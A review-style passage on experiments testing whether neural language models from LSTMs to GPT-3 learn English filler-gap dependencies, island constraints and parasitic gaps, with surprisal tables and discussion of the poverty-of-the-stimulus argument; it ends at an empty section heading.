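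| Adjunct ("what the patron got mad after the librarian placed __") | Lower score | Lower score |
| Complex noun phrase ("who the family bought the painting that depicted __") | Lower in three of four comparisons | Lower in all four |
| Subject ("who the painting by __ fetched a high price") | No reliable drop | Lower, but also lower where the phrase was an object |

The last row counts as a failure for both models. English allows "who the family bought the painting by __", where the same noun phrase is an object, so a learner has to treat subject and object positions differently. The Google model accepted gaps in both positions, and the Gulordava model resisted them in both.

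The larger network did no better overall, despite training on about ten times as much text. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that a general sequence learner can pick up the dependency and some of its constraints without a built-in preference for hierarchical structure.

### Do islands weaken every expectation?

A network might score low inside an island simply because sentences with islands are complicated and it loses track of earlier words. Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018), in *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies*, had found evidence for something like this. Their network gave questions that violate islands a lower probability than plain statements. But it also gave a lower probability to yes/no questions such as "Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?", which have no filler and cannot violate an island. They concluded that the network was responding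 to complexity and word order.

In *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) ran three controls on the same two LSTMs, still using the single score.

One control made the sentences more complex without adding an island. In "I know who the gardener reported the butler said you insulted __ at the party", two extra clauses come between the filler and the gap, and other items had as many as four. The Google model's score did not fall at any depth. For object gaps, the Gulordava model's score fell once there were three extra clauses, but both networks still connected the filler to the gap.

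Another control put the gap outside the part of the sentence that the filler belongs to. "The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot __ shocked the jury" is grammatical. "The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot the teller shocked __" is ungrammatical because "who" is inside the subject and cannot license a gap in the main clause. A network that only predicted a missing noun somewhere after "who" would accept both. Both LSTMs' scores dropped sharply in the ungrammatical version.

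The remaining control tested whether a model could use another kind of information, the gender of an earlier noun, inside an island. After "The actress said they insulted", a model should find "his friends" more surprising than "her friends". The researchers compared this preference with the one after "The actress said whether they insulted", and did the same for five other islands. The preference was no weaker inside any of the six islands.

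Together these results make a general loss of information unlikely. The pronoun control is the weakest of the three, since "actress" and "her" are associated regardless of sentence structure, and "his friends" is grammatical if "his" refers to another man. The model may retain an association like that even where it would lose a more demanding dependency. The extra clauses are a closer comparison because they require the model to retain the filler itself.

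The same paper added three islands. Both LSTMs had reliably lower scores for a gap in the second half of a coordination ("what the man bought the painting and __"), although the Google model's score remained above zero. Both also had lower scores when the gap separated a modifier from its noun, which linguists call a left-branch island ("what color you bought __ car"). Neither had a lower score when the gap was inside a subject that was itself a clause ("who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial"). By the paper's count, the Google model had learned five of seven islands and the Gulordava model six.

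The sixth, the subject island, is doubtful. The Gulordava model had failed it in 2018, but in the 2019 paper's example, "who the painting that depicted __ fetched a high price", the gap is inside a relative clause as well as a subject. The model could therefore have passed by learning the constraint on complex noun phrases.

### Splitting the score in two

A month later the same three researchers stopped using the combined score. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, reported its two halves separately:

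- Filled-gap effect: S(+filler, −gap) − S(−filler, −gap). How much more surprising is an object that fills the expected gap when there is a filler?
- Unlicensed-gap effect: S(−filler, +gap) − S(+filler, +gap). How much more surprising is a missing object when there is no filler?

The paper calls both "wh-effects". In the invented lion example they are 4 and 6 bits, which add up to the original 10. But 0 and 10 bits would give the same total, and would mean that the model had learned that gaps need fillers but not that fillers need gaps.

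The other reason for splitting the score was that the combined version has to be measured at a word that appears in all four sentences, such as "at". If a model predicts a gap, its surprisal should rise earlier, at the object "a gazelle". Scoring the halves separately lets the experimenter measure the filled-gap effect there.

Wilcox and colleagues used the two effects to test whether networks still expect a gap after an island. A filler's gap can come after an island, as in "I know who, after insulting the hostess, the count talked with __ on the balcony." A network that has learned about islands should therefore suspend its expectation of a gap during "after insulting the hostess" and resume it afterwards. They tested this on the two LSTMs and Transformer-XL.

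All three models partly recovered the unlicensed-gap effect after a relative clause, but only the Google model reliably did so after an adjunct. In that model, the lack of a filler added about 1 bit of surprisal at a gap inside an island and between 2 and 5 bits at a permitted gap after the island. Only the Google model recovered the filled-gap effect, and only after relative clauses. Even when the models recovered an effect, it was weaker than in sentences without an island. A combined score would have hidden the difference between the two effects.

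A gap inside an island should not use up the filler either, since the filler cannot belong there. After a gap inside an adjunct or relative clause, the LSTMs still assigned a higher probability to a later gap if there had been a filler, and the increase was much larger than after an ordinary subject gap. The Transformer showed this pattern only for relative clauses.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the argument about learning

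In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2021), Wilcox, Futrell and Levy repeated the tests with more sentences and added two larger Transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The paper appeared in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2024.

It also explains what the bits measure. Take "yesterday" after "I know what the lion devoured" and after "I know that the lion devoured". In either context, the probability of "yesterday" has two parts:

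P(yesterday) = P(yesterday | gap) × P(gap) + P(yesterday | no gap) × P(no gap)

The second part is close to zero, because "yesterday" can hardly follow "devoured" directly unless the object is missing. And once there is a gap, "yesterday" should be about equally likely in both contexts, so P(yesterday | gap) cancels out when one probability is divided by the other. This leaves

unlicensed-gap effect ≈ log₂ [P(gap after "what") / P(gap after "that")]

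An effect of 4 bits, roughly what the Google model had for subject gaps, means that the filler made a gap about 2⁴ = 16 times more probable. A larger effect is better for this half of the score, but not necessarily for the filled-gap effect. A filler requires a gap somewhere, but "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" can still continue "with __", so a good model need not assign high surprisal to "a gazelle".

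All four networks had learned the basic dependency, and again the 5-gram model had not. There is some evidence that the networks did more than reproduce the frequencies in their training text. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the researchers counted 21,041 subject gaps, 11,657 object gaps and 5,179 gaps after prepositions. In GPT-2 and both LSTMs, however, the expectation for a gap was strongest in object position. GPT-3's results were closer to the pattern in the articles.

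The 2022 revision of *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* uses two standards for islands. A model passes the relative standard if the filler has a reliably smaller effect inside the island than outside. The networks passed 28 of 32 of these tests, most convincingly for coordination, adjuncts and complex noun phrases. The absolute standard requires each of the two effects to be indistinguishable from zero inside the island, or to reverse. The networks passed 42 of 64 tests by this standard.

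| Model | Training text | Comparable human experience | Islands, absolute standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | About 1 billion words | An 80-year-old | 12 of 16 |
| Gulordava LSTM | 90 million tokens | An 8-year-old | 11 of 16 |
| GPT-2 | About 8 billion tokens | 10 lifetimes | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-3 | About 114 billion words | 100 lifetimes | 9 of 16 |

More text clearly did not help. The differences between models are small, though, and the absolute standard counts failure to detect an effect as success, so a model with noisy results passes more easily than one with precise results. The relative standard has the opposite problem. The Gulordava model failed the subject island partly because its effects were weak even in the permitted sentences and had little room to fall.

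GPT-3 also did worst on the test with the filler inside the subject. Its filled-gap effect shrank, as it should have, but the filler still lowered its surprisal at a gap in the main clause. As clauses were added, the dependency weakened sooner in both Transformers than in the LSTMs.

Many linguists have argued that islands are too hard to learn from ordinary input, so children must be born with constraints specific to language. Networks without such constraints learned many of the islands, including one network trained on about as much language as an eight-year-old has heard. Wilcox and colleagues' main conclusion is that this removes the argument from learnability. They say the case for innate constraints now depends on comparisons between languages, since similar islands recur in unrelated ones, with exceptions such as Norwegian. They attribute the networks' success to the training objective,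 because connecting fillers with gaps, and ignoring fillers inside islands, makes text easier to predict.

The newest of these models, GPT-3, dates from 2020, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current Transformer can do. The point about learnability is less dated, because one successful learner is enough to show that something can be learned from text. That point still depends on how successful these models were.

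### Number agreement

In "It was the lawyers who I think you said were upset", the verb after the gap is plural to agree with "the lawyers". Da Costa and Chaves (2020) argued in *Assessing the ability of Transformer-based Neural Models to represent structurally unbounded dependencies* that claiming a network has learned the dependency requires showing that it has also learned this agreement.

They wrote twenty clefts like this one and twenty matching questions ("Someone wondered which lawyers I think you said were ..."), with up to four clauses between the noun and the verb. Each item had a singular and a plural noun, and they compared the surprisal of "was" and "were".

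The two LSTMs from the earlier experiments failed in both constructions because they did not generally prefer the verb that agreed with the filler. Transformer-XL did only slightly better, and XLNet, another Transformer, also did badly. GPT-2 passed at every depth in both constructions, though its preference shrank as the number of clauses grew. BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it, passed everything except the questions with four clauses. It stopped matching the verb to the filler when a pronoun occupied the gap, as in "the boys who I think she were lost", so it was not just making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence.

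Da Costa and Chaves also gave the Transformers a version of the four-sentence test, with items such as "What did we talk about __ at the party?" Transformer-XL failed even at the shallowest level, while GPT-2 did moderately well. BERT did well when the hidden word was "at", but its pattern changed radically when the hidden word was an adverb at the end of the sentence, such as "yesterday". This dependence on the choice of word is a reason for caution about both the test and the model.

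The agreement results don't undermine the LSTMs' original scores, which showed that those networks responded to the combination of filler and gap. But unlike English speakers, the LSTMs seem to have detected that something was missing without reliably tracking whether it was singular or plural. GPT-2's success suggests that networks can learn agreement across a gap from text.

### Exceptions to islands

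Chaves (2020), in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, made a related complaint about islands. In his view, a network has learned a constraint only if it has also learned the exceptions. He tested the two LSTMs on three sets of exceptions.

Relative clauses after "there is" or "there were" allow gaps that other relative clauses do not, as in "This was the problem which there were many mathematicians who worked on __ for years." The combined score for such sentences was about 1.5 bits, compared with about 4 bits for simple sentences. The score was clearly positive, so the networks had some sensitivity to the dependency, but the Google model showed no filled-gap effect.

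Adjuncts also vary in acceptability. In an earlier experiment, 38 English speakers rated questions on a five-point scale and were fairly tolerant of conditional adjuncts, such as "What does Evan get grumpy if he is told to do __?", but much less tolerant of adjuncts with "because". Chaves adapted the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated items, which averaged 3.30 and 1.95, to the four-sentence test. The networks' scores were indistinguishable from zero for both groups, which means the networks treated all of the adjuncts as islands, including the ones people find tolerable.

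His third test used negation. "I wonder how fast the owner of the truck has driven at __" is fine, but adding "not" makes it odd, because there is no single speed at which the owner did not drive. Adding "not" did not reliably change either network's score.

Chaves concluded that the networks had probably picked up surface regularities, and that text alone may not be enough to learn constraints that depend on meaning and context. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these two LSTMs reduced their expectation of gaps where English usually forbids them but were not sensitive to the finer conditions. With only ten adjunct items, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Even if two LSTMs from 2016 and 2018 did miss these exceptions, that wouldn't show that text lacks the information needed to learn them.

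One of Chaves's criticisms was about the left-branch items. "What color you bought __ car" is bad, but to his ear so is "what color car", the phrase it comes from, so a low score might have nothing to do with the gap. The *Linguistic Inquiry* paper used "how expensive a car" instead, which is grammatical. Three of the four networks, all but GPT-2, still had reliably weaker effects for the left-branch gap.

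### What surprisal can and cannot measure

A sentence can be grammatical and still have a low probability. The Gulordava model assigned a total surprisal of 78 bits to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and 100 bits to the same words in reverse order, so the grammatical version was more probable. But it assigned 59 bits to "Snails died the old" and 70 bits to "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. Wilcox and colleagues give these figures to explain why they compare the same words in different contexts and never compare whole sentences. Chowdhury and Zamparelli's experiments did compare whole sentences, so they are more open to this problem.

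Surprisal is also not a reliable measure of how hard people find a sentence. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that it does not account for the size of the difficulty in some complex sentences, so people would not necessarily find a violation that scores 10 bits twice as disruptive as one that scores 5. The test can still show whether a filler changes the model's predictions, and whether it does so less inside an island.

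The main experiments were also limited by design, because almost all of the sentences were questions embedded under "I know". The *Linguistic Inquiry* paper concedes that a network could learn the dependency in these questions but not in relative clauses or topicalisation. It cites Ozaki and colleagues (2022), who found that the same models are sensitive to islands in other constructions, sometimes more strongly.

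## Does learning one construction help with another?

A network could pass the four-sentence test on questions, clefts and topicalisation without having learned that they share a dependency. It might have learned that a gap often follows "I know what" and, separately, that one often follows "It was the book that". With enough examples of every construction, this network would score as well as one that had learned a single dependency. The two should differ on a construction that is rare in the training text, because only the network with a single dependency can apply what it learned from questions.

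Researchers have tried to distinguish these learners using only the learners' predictions. Some compared common constructions with rare ones. Others trained a network a little more on one construction and checked whether its predictions for another improved.

### Common and rare constructions

In *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin (2022) tested the Google and Gulordava LSTMs on embedded questions and four other constructions. One was tough-movement, named after adjectives like "tough", in which the subject of the main clause is also the understood object of a later verb. The last column of the table shows how they removed the filler from each construction.

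| Construction | Filler and gap | Gap without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded wh-question | Clara knows what Mary bought __ last month. | *Clara knows that Mary bought __ last month. |
| Cleft | It was books that Mary bought __ last month. | *It was apparent that Mary bought __ last month. |
| Comparative | Mary bought more books this month than John bought __ last month. | *Mary bought a lot of books this month and John bought __ last month. |
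| Tough-movement | These books are impossible to finish __ in a day. | *It is impossible to finish __ in a day. |
| Topicalisation | These books, Mary bought __ last month. | *Mary bought __ last month. |

They used three measures. Local surprisal covers the object, if there is one, or otherwise the words just after the gap. Global surprisal is the average per word over the whole embedded clause. The third measure, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), corrects the probability of the whole sentence for its length and for how common its words are:

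SLOR = [log P(sentence) − log P(its words, from their frequencies alone)] / number of words

The wh-licensing interaction can be high even if a network has learned only half of the dependency, so Ozaki and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. Surprisal "flips" if adding a filler raises it when the position is occupied and lowers it when there is a gap. Surprisal "divides" by grammaticality if it is lower for the grammatical versions than for the ungrammatical ones.

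Suppose the surprisals for the lion sentences were 8 bits for "that" with an object, 12 for "what" with an object, 7 for "that" with a gap and 5 for "what" with a gap. These figures flip, because surprisal is higher for "what" than for "that" with an object (12 and 8) but lower with a gap (5 and 7). They do not fully divide, because the ungrammatical "that" with a gap (7) has lower surprisal than the grammatical "that" with an object (8).

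In practice, the division test was weaker than this. Ozaki and colleagues checked only whether grammatical versions had lower surprisal on average than ungrammatical ones. The difference between the two averages is exactly half the wh-licensing interaction, so only the flip test is stricter than the old score. The Gulordava model, for example, passed the division test for subject gaps, measured by global surprisal, without showing a flip.

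On the original 2018 questions, local surprisal flipped for both networks at all three gap positions, which is good evidence that the networks had learned both halves of the dependency. The other two measures flipped only for the Google model's subject gaps. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that these measures are less reliable because they include more words, whose frequencies and meanings also affect surprisal.

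The other constructions did less well. The table also gives the number of examples Ozaki and colleagues found in the Brown corpus, which covers many kinds of American English writing, and in a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

| Construction | Brown | *Wall Street Journal* | Where surprisal or SLOR flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded wh-question | 280 | 146 | All three measures, both networks |
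| Cleft | 108 | 65 | Global surprisal in both networks, local surprisal in the Google model |
| Comparative | 9 | 41 | Global surprisal, both networks |
| Tough-movement | 36 | 79 | Nowhere |
| Topicalisation | 119 | 14 | Nowhere |

Topicalisation was the clear failure. The combined effect often went the wrong way, and the grammatical versions were on average more surprising than the ungrammatical ones. The test sentences may be part of the problem. Except in the questions, Ozaki and colleagues filled the gap by repeating the filler, as in "These books, Mary bought these books last month". A network can easily predict a phrase it has just seen, so the repetition may have made an object in the gap less surprising.

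The strength of the licensing effect correlated with a construction's frequency in the *Wall Street Journal*. The correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 in absolute value (the sign depends on the measure). They depend heavily on the choice of corpus and were only 0.13 to 0.52 with the Brown corpus, since topicalisation is the second most common of the five constructions there. Ozaki and colleagues did not test for significance, because five constructions are too few.

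Even a firm link with frequency would not show that the networks learned each construction separately. A network that treated all the constructions as one dependency would still have to learn from examples that a noun phrase followed by a comma can be a filler. To test whether knowledge carries over, an experimenter has to change what the network has learned about one construction and look for an effect on another.

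### Priming a network

One way to test whether learning one construction helps with another is to adapt the priming experiments that psycholinguists run on people. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, took trained LSTMs and trained them further on 20 sentences with the same structure. They then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences, whose only words in common with the 20 were function words and some modifiers. Surprisal can fall further when it starts higher, so they subtracted the part of the drop that the starting surprisal predicted.

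They used 75 LSTMs and five kinds of relative clause, including "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country" and "The employee that welcomed the conspiracy quickly searched the buildings". For comparison, they wrote sentences with almost the same words but no gap, such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country."

Training on one kind of relative clause lowered surprisal more for the other kinds than for sentences without a gap. The experiment gives no evidence that the networks had learned to represent the presence of a gap, however, because networks with no previous training showed the same pattern just as strongly after the same 20 sentences. No single word appears in all five kinds of relative clause, but Prasad and colleagues suspected that the networks were responding to the word "and", which appeared in every sentence without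 a gap and in none of the relative clauses. The trained networks did show some finer groupings more strongly than the untrained ones, such as sentences with the same type of relative clause.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, found a similar problem with the method. They repeated the experiment with n-gram models and with LSTMs primed on scrambled sentences. Neither set-up could have relied on sentence structure, yet in both, six of the seven structures primed themselves more than they primed the others. The effects were smaller than those Prasad and colleagues found, but the original experiment set no minimum effect size.

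Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, responded by using scrambled sentences as a baseline and counting only the priming that exceeded it. They further trained five LSTMs on 15 sentences of one type and tested them on 25 of another. Some types were acceptable, such as "Who is it important to invite to our party?", and others broke island constraints, such as "What did you go home because you needed to do?"

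Acceptable and unacceptable sentences primed each other more than scrambled sentences primed either. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel concluded that the networks represent the existence of a filler-gap dependency in a way shared across constructions. Acceptable and unacceptable sentences both begin with an apparent filler, and a network processing words from left to right usually gets no evidence that a sentence is unacceptable until near the end.

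This conclusion is probably too strong. The experiment's sentences were mostly questions that began with a wh-word and an auxiliary verb, and scrambling destroys that opening as well as the dependency. The networks may simply have learned to expect more questions. The experiment also compared kinds of island, so it provides little evidence on whether learning questions helps with clefts or topicalisation.

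Bhattacharya and van Schijndel then looked for four principles that syntacticians have proposed to explain which gaps are possible:

- Subjacency: a phrase moving in short steps cannot pass an occupied stopping place.
- The Empty Category Principle: the surrounding structure must make a gap identifiable, which favours objects over subjects and adjuncts.
- L-marking: a phrase blocks movement out of it unless a word such as a verb assigns it a role, as a verb does to its object.
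- D-linking: a filler such as "which book", which suggests a known set of books, makes some island violations more acceptable.

If a network had learned one of these principles, sentences that obey it should prime each other, and so should sentences that violate it. But unrelated filler-gap sentences primed subjacency violations more than other subjacency violations did. For the Empty Category Principle and L-marking, priming was stronger between obeying and violating sentences than within either group.

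Only D-linked sentences, which contain a phrase like "which book", primed each other as predicted, but the shared word "which" may explain the effect. Unlike people, the networks did worse on "Which book did Will ask why John read?" than on "What did Will ask why John read?" But that comparison used average surprisal over whole sentences, so the difference may partly reflect how hard "book" is to predict.

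The networks therefore showed no sign of having learned the four principles. However, the principles come from particular theories of the 1970s and 1980s, which weakens the evidence against shared knowledge. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel accept that these theories may be wrong, but still think the principles would have been useful generalisations for a network to learn.

### Adding clefts and topicalisation to the training text

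In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) changed the training text, a method they took from research on parasitic gaps. They first tested the Gulordava LSTM and found that it had learned the basic dependency in wh-questions, clefts and tough-movement, but not in topicalisation.

They then trained the same kind of network again, on the original Wikipedia text plus 864 sentences from a cleft template. Half had a gap, like "It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today", and half did not, like "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". The test sentences used the same template with different words. If the network had learned a single dependency shared by all the constructions, getting better at clefts should have made it better at the others too.

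In sentences without islands, very little changed. The combined score rose from 3.8 to 4.1 for clefts and from 3.6 to 3.8 for wh-questions. The network still failed on topicalisation.

The results for islands were mixed. The network became better at ignoring fillers inside islands in clefts, and possibly in wh-questions, although the set of questions was small. It got worse in tough-movement. In Howitt and colleagues' regression, a filler initially lowered surprisal by 2.0 at an ordinary gap and by 0.9 at a gap inside an island, as in "These snacks are tough to buy the bag that carried __ here." After training on clefts, it lowered surprisal by 2.9 in both places. Howitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relied on superficial similarities between constructions.

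For the second experiment, they trained another network on the original text plus 864 sentences from a topicalisation template, half of which again had a gap. This time the added sentences had a clear effect, but only on one side of the dependency. The table gives the two halves of the score, calculated from their coefficients, for sentences like "These snacks, Mary bought __ today". The version without a filler began with a phrase such as "In fact" so that it also had a comma.

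| Effect in topicalisation | Original network | After 864 added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed-gap effect (a gap is more surprising without a filler) | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| Filled-gap effect (an object is more surprising after a filler) | −1.12 | −0.89 |
| Combined score | −1.12 | 0.25 |

The network had learned that a gap needs a filler, but not that a filler needs a gap. "The cheese" was still less surprising in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". The combined score was not reliably different from zero, so from that score alone, the network would have seemed to have learned almost nothing.

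Repetition is a less likely explanation for this failure than for the one Ozaki and colleagues found, because the object here is a different noun from the filler. Still, "snacks" makes "cheese" more likely regardless of the grammar, while "in fact" does not. The filler's gap could also come later, as in the lion sentences. These problems may have made the filled-gap effect look worse than it was. They probably don't fully explain the failure, because the cleft sentences also compared a noun with a less related word, and the effect there was in the right direction.

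Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learns constructions piecemeal, and that a model of human language learning needs biases specific to language.

### What a failure to transfer shows

The cleft experiment was a weak test of transfer in simple sentences, because the network had already learned the dependency in clefts, wh-questions and tough-movement, and its score for clefts barely rose. With so little improvement in clefts, little could transfer to topicalisation.

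The topicalisation sentences may also have affected other constructions. The network trained on them scored 4.5 for wh-questions, compared with 3.6 for the original network, and 2.4 for clefts, compared with 3.8. Howitt and colleagues don't discuss these differences, which are larger than the effect of the cleft sentences on clefts. But they appear to have trained only one network on each text, and two networks can differ just because they started from different random settings. Distinguishing transfer, good or bad, from chance would require training several networks on each text.

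The 432 added sentences with a gap made up only about one in 7,000 of the roughly three million sentences in the Wikipedia text, though the network went through the text up to 40 times. Howitt and colleagues doubt that more examples would change much, and cite van Schijndel and colleagues' finding that larger training corpora did little to improve syntax. But that finding concerned more text of the same general kind, not more examples of a rare construction.

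Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give a better idea of how much text can matter. They trained small Transformers on 80% of the same Wikipedia text and studied fifteen grammatical phenomena, such as agreement and the use of reflexive pronouns. For each phenomenon, they estimated which training sentences most helped the model prefer grammatical sentences, excluding any that contained the phenomenon itself. Retraining without the 60,000 most helpful sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without similar sentences chosen at random.

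So small networks can learn about one phenomenon from sentences that do not contain it. This makes it less surprising that adding 864 sentences from a template had little effect on other constructions. The comparison is limited, though, because the fifteen phenomena did not include filler-gap dependencies as such, and removing 60,000 carefully selected sentences is not the reverse of adding 864 from a template.

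The type of network is a less convincing explanation. Howitt and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across constructions in the small version of GPT-2, a Transformer, although they lacked the resources to retrain it. They also cite Patil and colleagues (2024), who found that LSTMs and Transformers of similar size generalised about equally well. Model size and the amount of training text may matter more.

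Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, tested a much larger model, Pythia 1.4B, a Transformer with 1.4 billion parameters. Their method is in effect priming with a single bad example. "I know who the man liked" can end there, so the model should predict a full stop rather than "him". They trained the model for a few steps on the sentence with "him" added, which made it more likely to predict "him". They then checked whether the same kind of mistake appeared in other constructions. For instance, they tested whether "it" became more likely relative to "was" after "Who the man liked", which begins a pseudo-cleft.

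They measured this change as a log odds-ratio:

change = log [P(it) / P(was)] after training − log [P(it) / P(was)] before training

They never tested on words they had trained on. They also subtracted the change in a matching sentence without a filler, such as one that began "That the man liked". This control deals with most of the problems in the earlier priming experiments, because the matching sentence has nearly the same words and the same possible continuations.

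The mistake spread much more to other filler-gap constructions than to the matching sentences without fillers. Rozner and Shain repeated the experiment on versions of the model saved during its training. In an untrained model, the mistake did not spread. At step 512 it spread about equally to both kinds of sentence, which suggests the model was grouping sentences by their likely next words. By step 2,000 the model had begun to distinguish sentences with fillers from those without. Boguraev and colleagues had already found shared structure in the same model by changing its internal activations.

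These results show that at least one language model connects its filler-gap constructions, so Howitt and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for language models in general. But Howitt and colleagues were trying to measure directly whether learning one construction helps a model learn another, while Rozner and Shain tested Pythia after it had already seen large numbers of questions, relative clauses and clefts. Pythia could have learned these constructions separately at first and connected them later, in which case knowing one would not have helped it learn the next.

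Their result matters most for comparisons with children, who hear far less language than a large model reads and almost no topicalisation. The Gulordava network was trained on roughly as much language as an eight-year-old has heard, and it still did not master topicalisation from 432 examples with a gap. If children extend what they know about questions to topicalisation, they differ from the network, but this does not establish that a bias specific to language explains the difference. The network's training text came from an encyclopedia, which contains far fewer questions than conversation does, so it had less chance to learn from the construction that children hear most. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, point out that the relevant input is hard to measure in detail on a large scale, and they automatically detect filler-gap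 dependencies in transcripts of speech to children.

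## Parasitic gaps and the argument about innate grammar

Howitt and colleagues took their network's trouble with topicalisation as a sign that people have learning biases specific to language. That conclusion belongs to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Noam Chomsky introduced more than fifty years ago. Linguists have disputed the argument ever since, partly because nobody could measure how much a learner without innate grammar would learn from the language a child hears. Language models make a rough measurement possible.

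### The argument in steps

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, divide the argument into five steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. A child has to find the right grammar among many possible ones.
2. The language the child hears is not enough to rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably find the right one anyway.
4. A learner without biases specific to language could not do this from the same input.
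5. Therefore, children have biases specific to language.

Step 2 is plausible because parents rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. For some constructions, children also hear few or no grammatical examples. They then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what ordinary questions suggest about topicalisation.

Step 4 is stronger here than in the version by Yang and colleagues, who claim only that it is "not obvious" how a general learner could succeed. But the conclusion needs the stronger claim, because if some general learner could succeed, children might be learners of that kind.

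Researchers can test step 4 with a language model. If a network without built-in grammar learned a construction from the amount and kind of language a child hears, then learning it would not require biases specific to language, although children might still have them. Failure is less informative, because a better general learner might have succeeded on the same text. Success after training on a thousand times as much language as a child hears doesn't count against step 4 either.

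### Two constructions with more gaps than fillers

In "Which explanation did you reject __ without considering __?", the second gap, inside the adjunct, is parasitic because it depends on the first. If "reject" has an object after it, the first gap is gone and the sentence is ungrammatical, as in "Which explanation did you reject the proposal without considering __?"

A parasitic gap can also come before the gap it depends on. "I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon" is about a person who will be annoyed when John talks to them. The first gap is inside the subject, "John's talking to __", which is an island. It becomes unacceptable if "annoy" has an object of its own, as in "I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon." (Even the good version is hard to read, which matters later.)

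The other construction is across-the-board movement, with a gap in each half of a coordination, as in "I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon." These two gaps depend on each other, whereas a parasitic gap depends on another gap that can occur without it.

In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir chose parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement to answer Wilcox and colleagues' claim that networks can learn wh-dependencies and islands from text. Lan and colleagues accept that the networks do well on simple sentences. But a learner could handle those with two crude rules, that each filler has one gap and that islands contain none. Both rules give the wrong answer for the two chosen constructions, which are therefore a better test of whether the learner has found the right grammar.

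### How seven models did

Lan and colleagues used templates to write 8,064 sets of four sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give the surprisals that GPT-2 assigned in one of the parasitic-gap sets:

| Filler | Gap after "bother" | Sentence | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | I know who Bob's talking to __ is about to bother __ soon. | "soon": 22.98 bits |
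| Yes | No | *I know who Bob's talking to __ is about to bother you soon. | "you": 4.14 bits |
| No | Yes | *I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother __ soon. | "soon": 23.34 bits |
| No | No | I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother you soon. | "you": 5.77 bits |

The model's preference for a gap is the difference between two surprisals:

preference for a gap = S("you") − S("soon")

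Lan and colleagues applied two tests. The preference test uses only the sentences with a filler, and a model passes if its preference is above zero. Here the preference is 4.14 − 22.98 = −18.84, so GPT-2 fails badly. To pass the difference test, a model only needs a higher preference with a filler than without one. Without a filler, the preference is 5.77 − 23.34 = −17.57, which is higher than −18.84, so GPT-2 fails again, though by 1.27 bits.

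The difference test is the wh-licensing interaction with its terms reordered, so it can be split into the same two halves. The filler made "soon" 0.36 bits less surprising, as it should. But it also made "you" 1.63 bits less surprising, when it should have made "you" more surprising.

Both tests are lenient, since even a tiny margin is enough for a model to pass a set. The table gives the percentage of sets each model passed. The figures for human experience assume that a child hears about 11 million words a year.

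| Model | Training text | Comparable human experience | Preference test, parasitic gaps | Preference test, across-the-board | Difference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES LSTM | 8.6 million tokens of speech to children | 10 months | At most 18.1% | At most 30.1% | Low |
| CHILDES Transformer | The same | 10 months | At most 18.1% | 30.1% | Low |
| Wikipedia LSTM (Gulordava) | 90 million tokens | 8 years | 18.1% | At most 30.1% | Low |
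| Wikipedia Transformer | 90 million tokens | 8 years | 1.3% | 13.7% | 14.4% parasitic, 56.7% across-the-board |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion tokens | 730 years | 5.6% | At most 30.1% | 68.8% parasitic, under 80% across-the-board |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion tokens | 10,300 years | 40.9% | 71.6% | High |
| GPT-J | 402 billion tokens | 36,540 years | At most 18.1% | At most 30.1% | High |

Lan and colleagues found only the results of GPT-3 and GPT-J convincing on the difference test, and those two models were trained on far more words than any child hears. They concluded that the models provide no evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for wh-dependencies. That conclusion seems right for these two constructions and these models.

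The Wikipedia Transformer's 14.4%, though, is well below the 50% or so that a model that had learned nothing relevant might be expected to score by luck. In most sets, it preferred a gap less when there was a filler than when there wasn't. It may have treated the gap after "talking to" as the filler's only gap. Wilcox and colleagues' LSTMs had learned that a filler normally has one gap, and a model that applied this rule too strictly would do worse than chance on parasitic gaps.

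### Retraining with extra examples

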